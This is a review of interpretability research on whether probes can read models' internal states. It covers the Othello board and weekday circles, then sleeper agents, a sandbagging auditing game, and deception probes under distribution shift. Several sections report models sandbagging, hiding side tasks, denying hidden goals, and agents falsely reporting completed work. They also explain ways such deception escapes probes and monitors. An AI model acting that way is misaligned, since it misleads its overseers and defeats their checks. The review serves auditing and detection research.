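Li and colleagues fitted probes to label each square of the board as black, white or empty. In the best layer, a linear probe labelled 79.6% of squares correctly, and a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, labelled 98.3% correctly. A linear probe on an untrained copy of the model reached 73.3%, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could detect. They concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one. They also edited activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

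Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
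|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "mine"/"yours" labels and black/white labels. Let m be +1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when m and p are equal, as in the first section's example of two ±1 entries. Black discs are "mine" on about half of all turns and "yours" on the rest, so black and white discs have nearly the same average along the direction the model uses to separate "mine" from "yours". A nonlinear probe can combine m with p, which is why it succeeded even with black/white labels.

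The 75% accuracy of Othello-GPT's linear probes for black and white probably reflects almost no information about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time. An auditor who saw only the overall accuracy could easily mistake it for a faint signal about the whole board.

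Fitting one linear probe to Black's turns and another to White's would have avoided the miss, because within each group the two sets of labels differ only in name. The equal-means theorem also supports comparing within known groups, but the auditor has to think of grouping the data by whose turn it is.

The linear directions also affect the model's output. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors with this edit, 2.72 without it, and 0.12 with the earlier method based on the nonlinear probe. To remove a disc, they moved the activations in the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

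They also found that in the second half of a game, the model had often computed the correct moves before the layer where a linear probe could read the whole board. They suggest it may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. An auditor who examined only that earlier layer would find an incomplete board, even though the model had already computed the correct moves.

Later work supports the claim that models trained on Othello represent its board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout.

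The rules of Othello determine the board from the moves, so both probing teams had perfectly accurate labels, but the first team still chose labels that did not match how the model represented the board. An auditor looking for falsehood could make the same mistake. Suppose a model encodes whether a statement agrees with the user, and separately whether the user is right. The statement is true when both hold or neither does. If users are right half the time, regardless of whether the statement agrees with them, a linear probe for truth can fail on these two features, as the probe for black discs did.

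### Weekdays on a circle

Relabelling allowed the Othello board to be described as a set of directions, but some features cannot be described this way because the network spreads them over several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes activations in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as counting forward a given number of days from a weekday. The researchers found the circles using sparse autoencoders and a test for features that cannot be split into separate one-dimensional parts. They did not need to label activations by weekday first, so an auditor could run the same search without knowing what the model contained, although someone would still have to recognise what the result meant.

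Linear probes can still work when a model represents a concept as a circle. If the seven days of the week are spaced equally around a circle, a straight line can separate any one day, or any run of neighbouring days, from the rest, so linear probes for "Monday" and for "weekend" both work. Reading the position along a single direction is not enough to identify every day, because two points on the circle can have the same position along that direction, but two directions together give the exact position.

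The problem arises for labels that alternate around the circle. Suppose an auditor asks whether a month is odd-numbered. The odd months form a regular hexagon, and the even months form another with the same centre. The two classes therefore have equal means, so the circle linearly guards the label. The best linear boundary gets only seven of the twelve months right, by cutting off a single month, even though each month's position on the circle identifies it exactly.

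That calculation concerns a perfect circle in a plane. A real layer has thousands of other dimensions, and if any of them help to distinguish individual months, a linear probe on the whole activation may still succeed. The probe can miss the information only if no straight line in the plane separates the labels and the other dimensions hold no copy that the probe can use.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circle, arguing that the weekdays sit at the ends of separate spokes. Its analysis of ordinary text takes 49,678 passages that end in a weekday and replaces the last word with each of the seven days, keeping the context fixed. This is meant to separate movement around the circle from shifts caused by the surrounding text, either of which could place an activation between two days. The dispute bears on the 2024 work's claim that models have a continuous notion of time. It matters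 less to someone probing for Monday, because a flat boundary can separate one day from the others in either arrangement.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that their example challenges the idea that features are directions at all, whereas the circles challenge only the idea that a feature has one dimension. They studied recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and update a single activation after each one. The networks had to read up to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, then repeat them in order. Even the smallest network, whose activation had 48 entries, repeated 95% of sequences without error. The network has only the activation at the end of the input to work from, so that activation must contain the sequence.

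A linear code would give each symbol in each position its own direction, so the network would have to distinguish roughly 300 directions. The larger networks do something like this. The smaller ones use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and mark its position by size, with each later token added at a smaller scale. The researchers call this an onion representation. When the network repeats the sequence, it identifies the token with the largest scale, subtracts it and finds the next one.

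A toy version with two symbols and one dimension shows what this does to a linear probe. Write each token s as +1 or −1 and store the sequence as

h = s₁ + 0.4·s₂ + 0.16·s₃ + …,

where each factor is 0.4 times the one before. The later terms can never outweigh an earlier one, so the sign of h gives s₁. Subtracting s₁ leaves a number whose sign gives s₂, and so on, until every token is known exactly.

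A linear probe on h can only set a threshold. It reads s₁ perfectly. For s₂, two random sequences with different second tokens fall in the right order if their first tokens agree, and otherwise their order depends entirely on the first token. The AUROC is therefore 0.75. In general, it is

AUROC for token k = ½ + 1/2ᵏ,

which is 0.625 for the third token and 0.502 for the ninth. The class means are never exactly equal, so the ninth token is not linearly guarded. But an auditor would need roughly 700,000 test sequences to have a good chance of telling that AUROC from 0.5, even though a few subtractions recover the token without error.

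Csordás and colleagues fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the real networks to predict all positions at once. They also fitted an "onion probe", designed to remove one token at a time.

| Entries in the activation | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% |

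Small size alone does not explain why the linear probe fails on the small networks. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that received no feedback about the tokens they had already repeated, and so could not peel the sequence in this way. When these networks had 64 entries, a linear probe read them with 89% accuracy.

The onion code also explains how the small networks produce their output. In the 64-entry network, the researchers replaced one token by subtracting its vector and adding another token's vector at the scale for that position. The network then repeated the altered sequence correctly 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the best edit that assumed separate linear subspaces.

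The labels in this experiment were perfect, and the linear probe failed because it had the wrong form. An ordinary neural network probe did little better, so an auditor who took its failure as confirmation that the concept was absent would have been wrong again. The researchers designed the onion probe only after examining how the network's internal gates closed as it read, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model has no comparable hint about what shape to look for.

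No one knows how often this happens in large language models. The code suits a task in which tokens come out in a fixed order, and the experiments cover only one type of recurrent network. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that large models face similar pressure to compress because they must fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few dimensions.

### Sleeper agents

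A network needs information about boards, weekdays and token sequences to do its task. Auditors usually worry about dispositions, which researchers study by deliberately training them into models. A sleeper agent, for example, is a model trained to behave normally until its prompt contains a trigger, and then to do something harmful. Anthropic published the detector described in the first section, which MacDiarmid and colleagues built from generic yes-or-no questions. It worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, whether the harm was writing code with security holes or insulting the user.

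This result is more useful to an auditor than the earlier ones because fitting the probe required no labels for the hidden behaviour. Anthropic stresses that the question pairs contain no information about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The researchers needed the trigger only to measure how well the probe worked.

An auditor who lacks the trigger can't repeat that measurement. A sleeper agent is not about to misbehave on an ordinary prompt, so a low score there is correct. Over a million ordinary prompts, a harmless model would be expected to produce low scores, and so would a sleeper agent whose trigger appears in none of them. The probe can therefore support claims about the individual inputs tested, but not the claim that the model has no hidden behaviour.

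Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect, because the training rewards the model for separating prompts into two groups and treating them very differently. Anthropic attributes its probes' success to this distinction being linear and highly salient in the activations, and leaves open whether deception that arose naturally would look the same. As the formulas for difference-of-means probes showed, noise from high-variance directions can obscure a difference along a low-variance one. Detecting a large planted difference is therefore weak evidence that the same method would detect a faint one.

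### An auditing game on sandbagging

A blind test is closer to a real audit. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran one at the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them.

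The red team made both sandbaggers by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each model scored at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task, showing that it had the ability. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Oak's password was a change in how the prompt indented the list of available tools. The rules barred the red team from training models directly against probes but allowed it to add distracting habits that it expected to confuse the probes.

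The blue team had no labels for sandbagging, so it instead asked each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with true or false statements, and fitted linear probes to distinguish the two sets of activations. It then applied the probes to the models' answers in the evaluations.

| Model | What the red team had made | What the deception probes showed |
|---|---|---|
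| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | Clearly raised scores on many tasks |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges only | Scores with no interpretable pattern |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | Many false alarms |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages | Raised scores against a small baseline |
| Yew | Benign copy of the weaker model | No clear sign of sandbagging |

The probes were right about Cedar, where reading transcripts and trying different prompts had revealed nothing. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, and it classified one model in five correctly. It gave Cedar a 25% probability of sandbagging and recommended it as the only model fit for release, while giving all three benign models probabilities above 90%.

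Some of this distrust was reasonable. Double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the team could see this but could not subtract the effect. Maple's scores looked raised because they were compared with a small set of harmless conversations. They no longer looked raised when Taylor and colleagues used a larger and more varied set after the game.

The choice of baseline can also cause misses. The team measured each model's scores relative to its scores in those harmless conversations, so if a model's activations there already resemble deception, its scores during the evaluation look low. Taylor and colleagues warn that an adversarial model could exploit this.

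Oak's probe failed, and the blue team saw signs of this without knowing whether Oak was sandbagging. The team had instructed each model to sandbag and checked whether its probe's scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team disregarded that probe instead of treating its readings as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging. After the game, using the password, the researchers found that Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was not.

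It is less clear why the probes missed Oak. The distracting habits seem to have interfered with fitting. A model can also do badly at a hacking challenge without saying anything false, which is partly why the red team chose such tasks. Or there may have been no deception to find. Oak learned to copy a weaker model's answers, and it may have done so automatically, without representing itself as hiding anything. In that case, the probes correctly indicated that the concept they had learned was absent, and the blue team's mistake would have been to use that concept as a stand-in for sandbagging. The password shows what a model can do, but not which of these explanations is correct.

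Probes trained to detect sandbagging itself did no better. After the game, Taylor and colleagues fitted probes to transcripts of the weaker model with and without instructions to underperform. These probes gave higher sandbagging scores for Cedar on the hacking challenges and at noughts and crosses, but not on a large set of reasoning questions where it was also sandbagging. They also failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

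Training the models on a single correct solution revealed more, raising Cedar's scores enough for the blue team to identify it in a second phase. The team had no time to try this training on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

The game can't be used to estimate a miss rate for deception probes. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models across two games and one blue team don't support quantitative claims. If Cedar counts as a catch and Oak as a miss, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 97%, even if the two are treated as independent draws from a population of sandbaggers. Both came from the same base model, and a model that a malicious developer trains to underperform may be quite different from one that decides to underperform.

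### Secret words and a trained reader

Deception probes use a question that the auditor chooses in advance. Activation oracles are meant to remove that restriction. They are language models trained to answer ordinary-language questions about another model's activations, so an auditor can ask what that model is hiding without first guessing the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether training an oracle on the model under study improves it.

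Researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to keep a word secret, with four copies for each of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). Half of the copies gave helpful clues without naming the word, and the other half refused to reveal it. The researchers recorded activations in five situations, ranging from requests for a hint to unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?"

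For the copies that gave clues and had trained only on the word game, a standard oracle, trained on the original Qwen3-8B, named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a copy with the same secret word named it 35% of the time. The researchers found that an oracle could learn to overlook the one word that was always present in its training. They had expected training on a model to make an oracle especially good at reading that model.

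Linear probes, by contrast, could tell which of the five words a copy was hiding, or that it was the original model with no secret. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the activations averaged over each reply, and its accuracy was above 98% in every situation and at all three layers tested, where guessing would give 16.7%. When an oracle failed to say the word, other linear probes fitted to the oracle's own activations could usually still identify it. For replies to requests for a hint, their accuracy near the oracles' last layer was about 93%. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from middle layers 18 to 23 restored more of the missing word's probability than removing it from other groups of layers. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle extracts the information but fails to turn it into an answer.

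Bersia and Gaintseva add a caveat to the figures above 98%. They tested the probes by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, but they did not keep each fine-tuned copy's activations together, so every copy contributed to both the training and the test data. Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, and a probe could learn to recognise the four copies that hide "leaf" from changes unrelated to leaves.

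This is a serious possibility because probes identified the secret word with at least 98.3% accuracy even when the model was doing arithmetic and had no need for the word. If each copy leaves a stable mark on its activations, a linear probe could do equally well with the 20 copies sorted into five arbitrary groups, because 20 distinct marks in thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly separable under any labelling. A stricter test is to fit the probe to some copies and evaluate it on others. Bersia and Gaintseva partly did this by training probes under one combination of fine-tuning method and situation and testing them under others. They report that the trace of the word carried over to many conditions. That supports a signal shared between copies, though copies with the same secret word also had similar training data.

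The comparison between probe and oracle is also uneven. The probe learned from examples labelled with the right answer and chose from six options, while the oracle had to produce the word from its whole vocabulary. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't label the examples, so they couldn't train the probe that scored above 98%, and a probe for the wrong five words would find nothing useful.

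Another method in the study needs a copy of the original model but no list of candidate words. It takes the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, then ranks words by passing this difference through the model's output layer. The secret word ranked high for copies that gave hints, but it was much harder to find for copies trained to refuse, and in some situations the ranking was close to that of a shuffled baseline. An auditor without labels would therefore have struggled most with the models trained to be most secretive, even though the labelled probe was almost perfectly accurate for all of them.

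## Tests of deception and harm probes on unfamiliar data

Researchers train deception probes on lies they have collected or prompted, but an auditor wants a probe to catch lies outside its training data. To test for this, researchers train a probe on one kind of deception and test it on another. Much of the recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025).

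They built the training set from plain facts, each of which appeared twice, once after a system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation) telling the model to be honest and once after one telling it to be deceptive. The model's reply was the same true statement in both versions, cut off shortly before its end so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. Since only the instruction differs within a pair, the difference in activations should reflect an intention to deceive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reused this design.

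Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on layer 22 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and scored each response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. They tested the probe on scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations or played characters with a reason to lie. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They considered probes promising for future monitoring, but judged this performance not good enough for a robust defence against deception.

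The 1% false alarm rate applies to chats unrelated to deception. The same threshold could produce more false alarms on honest replies from characters with a reason to lie, because these are harder to distinguish from deceptive replies.

### How new data lead to misses

In the earlier example, the scores of lies and honest statements form two bell curves 4.4 standard deviations apart. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, the probe misses 2% of lies. The table shows what happens if the auditor keeps that threshold while the data change.

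| Change in the new data | AUROC | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 2% |
| Lies score 2 standard deviations lower | 0.955 | 47% |
| Lies and honest statements both score 2 standard deviations lower | 0.999 | 47% |
| Lies score the same as honest statements | 0.5 | 99% |

On unfamiliar data, lies alone can score lower if the probe relied partly on something that accompanied lies in the training data, such as a villainous tone, and the new lies lack it. All scores can fall together if the new inputs have a different format. This doesn't change the ranking, so an auditor who computes only the AUROC won't notice that the probe misses more lies at the same threshold. Lies can score the same as honest statements if the model represents the new kind of lie along a direction that has no weight in the probe. Ben-David and colleagues' bound on errors under distribution shift covers all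 of these cases, but computing one of its terms requires labels from the new population.

### New scenarios and new styles

Bajwa and Poesio fitted five probes to honest and deceptive pairs on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three of them perfectly separated honest from deceptive examples on held-out facts. They then tested the probes on two unfamiliar datasets. In the first, called AI Liar, the answer is identical in both versions of an example, and the situation described in the system prompt makes it honest or deceptive. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on its 54 examples. The second, the role-play set from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, has 742 examples and keeps the situation the same while varying the answer. The best probe reached only 0.706 on this set, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on the larger model.

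Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar was easier because it resembles the training data, where the context also determines whether the text is deceptive. A probe that had learned to recognise contexts that call for deception would do well on AI Liar and badly on role-play. They attribute the gap between their result and the original probe's 0.964 mainly to model size, an explanation their single-model experiment couldn't test.

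Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found more direct evidence that such probes detect the context. He fitted probes to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual questions and system prompts that asked for honest or false answers. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probes detected those examples about as accurately as the ones in which the model did lie, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively for the largest model. A low score from such a probe is therefore evidence that nobody told the model to lie, but it may not rule out a lie that nobody asked for.

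The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on fresh questions at every model size. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, academic prose and sarcasm. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model. He thinks the probes had relied on incidental features of plain answers, and that larger models overwrite more of those features because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

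With four of the styles added to the training data, the mean AUROC on the other four rose to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the failure came from narrow training data. But for the larger model, the second experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles scored 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Most of the recovery therefore came from the change of layer, and the added styles contributed 0.062. In either case, the model's activations still distinguished the two conditions even though the first probe ranked them at random.

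The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted to instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on cases where the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. Probes fitted directly to those two sets scored 1.00 on them.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether using the same training data better could prevent such failures. They fitted a probe to the role-play set on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on reports that might conceal insider trading and on sandbagging. They then refitted it using only some of the training data's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

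| How they obtained the probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Fitted to role-play, 19 components chosen without test labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Fitted to role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted to the test set's own labels, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the first 100 components contained the information. The third row comes from a search that added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved detection on labelled examples from the new set. The search needed about 15. The weights still came from role-play, so the original probe had failed mostly because it used too many other directions.

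An auditor without labels for the new kind of deception can't run that search. For the second row, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. Keeping only the top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the search's result on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. They tested one model, one layer and one training set.

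### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

An AUROC of 0.147 is far from chance, because reversing the scores gives 0.853. The probe's scores depend on something related to the label, but in the wrong direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen. A system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies.

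1. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe for "the true bit" and a probe for "the expected answer" therefore have identical labels, and the fitting procedure returns the same probe for both.
2. With rivals, the true bit and the expected answer are always opposites. A score that follows the expected answer puts rival conversations in exactly the wrong order for the truth.
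3. On rival conversations, the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also an expected-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994.

Jayabahu calls this complete overlap of labels perfect aliasing. Which of the two the probe will follow on rival conversations depends on the strength of each feature in the activations, since the labels can't distinguish them. Suppose the activation stores the true bit as t = ±1 and the expected answer as a = ±1, with the answer three times as strong, so that the activation is (t, 3a). With allies, a = t, and the two classes lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Logistic regression and the difference of means both give weights proportional to (1, 3), so the score is t + 9a. With rivals, a = −t and the score is −8t, so the probe ranks the two classes in reverse even though the activation still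 contains t. If the truth were three times as strong instead, the score would be 9t + a, or 8t with rivals, and the same procedure would produce a perfect truth probe.

If the researcher fits the probe to conversations with both allies and rivals, *a* no longer predicts the true bit, so the probe gives it no weight. Jayabahu tried this on Gemma-2-9B after rewarding the model for playing the game, which taught it to lie to rivals in every test. At the final layer, the probe fitted only to ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. The probe fitted to both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor with only the first probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth when it lied.

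A monitor could also miss the lies if it raises an alarm only when the model's answer differs from the probe's prediction of the true answer. With rivals, the probe fitted to allies tends to predict the model's false answer, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Testing the probe on more honest conversations wouldn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts and compared a probe refitted for each prompt with one fitted to a single reference prompt. On one prompt, both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the reference probe's was 0.986. Aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe. Two reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted to conversations with allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on conversations with rivals.

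The probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. It also needed labelled lies, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe could be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For one model, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes copying less likely. However, no model lied reliably in that version.

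Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers reported. Training can also make a model's activations less readable to a probe.

### High AUROC, low recall

A probe that ranks unfamiliar cases well can still miss most of them at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents did everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as corrupted files or a notice threatening their future use. A language model then compared the agents' reports with records of their actions and labelled explicit false claims as falsification. For example, one agent used up its quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

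The researchers fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression on its activations to detect falsification. They tested it on transcripts from Google's Gemini models, 37 with falsification and 295 without, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. The table compares the measured recall with the recall expected if the scores for the two classes formed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC.

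| False-positive rate allowed | Measured recall | Recall with bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% |

The measured figures are imprecise because they correspond to 7, 21 and 37 catches out of only 37 positives. Even with all 37 caught at the 5% false-positive rate, the true miss rate could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The false-positive rates also understate how often honest transcripts are flagged, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but catches per transcript. The agents took 16 turns on average, and if false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one in about 28% of honest transcripts of that length.

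These probes measured GLM's activations as it read what Gemini had written. A low score could mean that GLM did not detect the contradiction in the transcript, and it can't certify that Gemini's own activations contained no sign of deception.

The choice of threshold caused a similar problem in a study of probes for harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process. On types of prompt that the probes hadn't seen, their AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 across four models. On OR-Bench, a set by other authors, their AUROC for distinguishing toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful was 0.669 to 0.840.

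At a threshold where the probes detected 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they detected only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they detected 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

Overfitting probably explains part of the fall from 90%. The 90% threshold caught fewer toxic prompts than the default, so it must have been stricter. But with an AUROC near 0.9, catching 90% of unseen unsafe prompts should normally require a more lenient threshold than the default. Tsatsos probably set the threshold on the probes' training prompts, which a linear probe in 3,584 or more dimensions can separate without error. An auditor who used that threshold on OR-Bench would miss most of the toxic prompts. Tsatsos advises recalibrating on each new data set.

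The same study found that the probes' performance changed little when the model itself was trained further. Developers often train a new model from an existing one, either by teaching it to follow instructions or by distillation, which here meant training it on a stronger model's written reasoning. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two such successors. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

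If two round Gaussian clouds simply rotated by an angle θ, a fixed probe would keep cos θ of the distance between them, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was into directions that don't affect their scores. So an auditor may be able to reuse a probe on a successor model, though it would still miss the unfamiliar prompts it missed on the original model.

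### What counts as a lie

To measure a miss rate, an auditor needs cases in which the model was certainly deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough of them. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

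Some deceptive behaviour may be habitual rather than planned. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which avoided the monitor's penalty. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have learned to write about some nationalities in a certain way. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

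Researchers often get a model to lie by casting it as a character with a reason to lie. The model may then be following instructions to play a part, without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so if its answers in two conversations contradict each other, both may be sincere.

Wrong labels can make a probe's miss rate look too high or too low. Suppose an auditor has 100 examples labeled as lies, but 20 of them are fiction. A probe that flags only the 80 real lies has a measured miss rate of 20%, when its true miss rate is zero. If 90 of the 100 are fiction and the probe flags only those, its measured miss rate is 10%, even though it missed all 10 real lies.

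Smith and colleagues suggest changing the prompt slightly to test whether the model's behaviour depends on what its audience believes, as a poker player's bluff depends on what the opponent is likely to think. Researchers can also look for a motive in the model's written reasoning, a method that Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but possibly not for future ones. They expect these and other workarounds to help but not to be sufficient.

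Another workaround is to detect lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, and leave intentions aside. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a collection of lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in the kind of belief the lie is about. Existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of these lies, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied.

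### Training on many kinds of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also target statements that the model believes to be false. They tested whether more varied training data would help, and assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most are conversations in which someone asks the model a follow-up question, such as whether its last answer was accurate, and it replies truthfully or falsely. Others come from deception games, models under pressure to lie, and assistants that misreport what their tools returned. In almost every transcript, earlier text shows whether the statement is false. An audit by another language model estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

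They then tested the probes on agents secretly pursuing a side task the user hadn't requested. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Their baselines were language models that read the record of the agent's actions.

| Test | Strongest probe, AUROC | Strongest text-based monitor, AUROC |
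|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena, 628 main tasks | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a strong text-based monitor did. Results on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the researchers added training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples.

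The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the agent's activations could reflect the system prompt that told it about the side task, while the text-based monitors didn't see that prompt. But a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the instruction, because steps taken before the side task began counted as negatives. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, so recall might be lower at a threshold fixed in advance.

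The strongest probes were mostly nonlinear and combined information from many layers and tokens. For most of the larger models, an average of linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of them on SHADE-Arena. But on Kimi K3, the linear average reached only 0.89, while the two probes that drew on the most layers and tokens reached 0.98. An auditor using only the linear average would have missed signals present in that model.

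Some of the hardest tests involved lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and every type of probe detected these answers with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model tested. The researchers also tested eight models that had been fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of them, the probes distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7%. The models' own probabilities for admitting or denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC across the eight models of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probes.

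The worst result was 63%, for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. It rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example, the model may not have believed it had this goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie.

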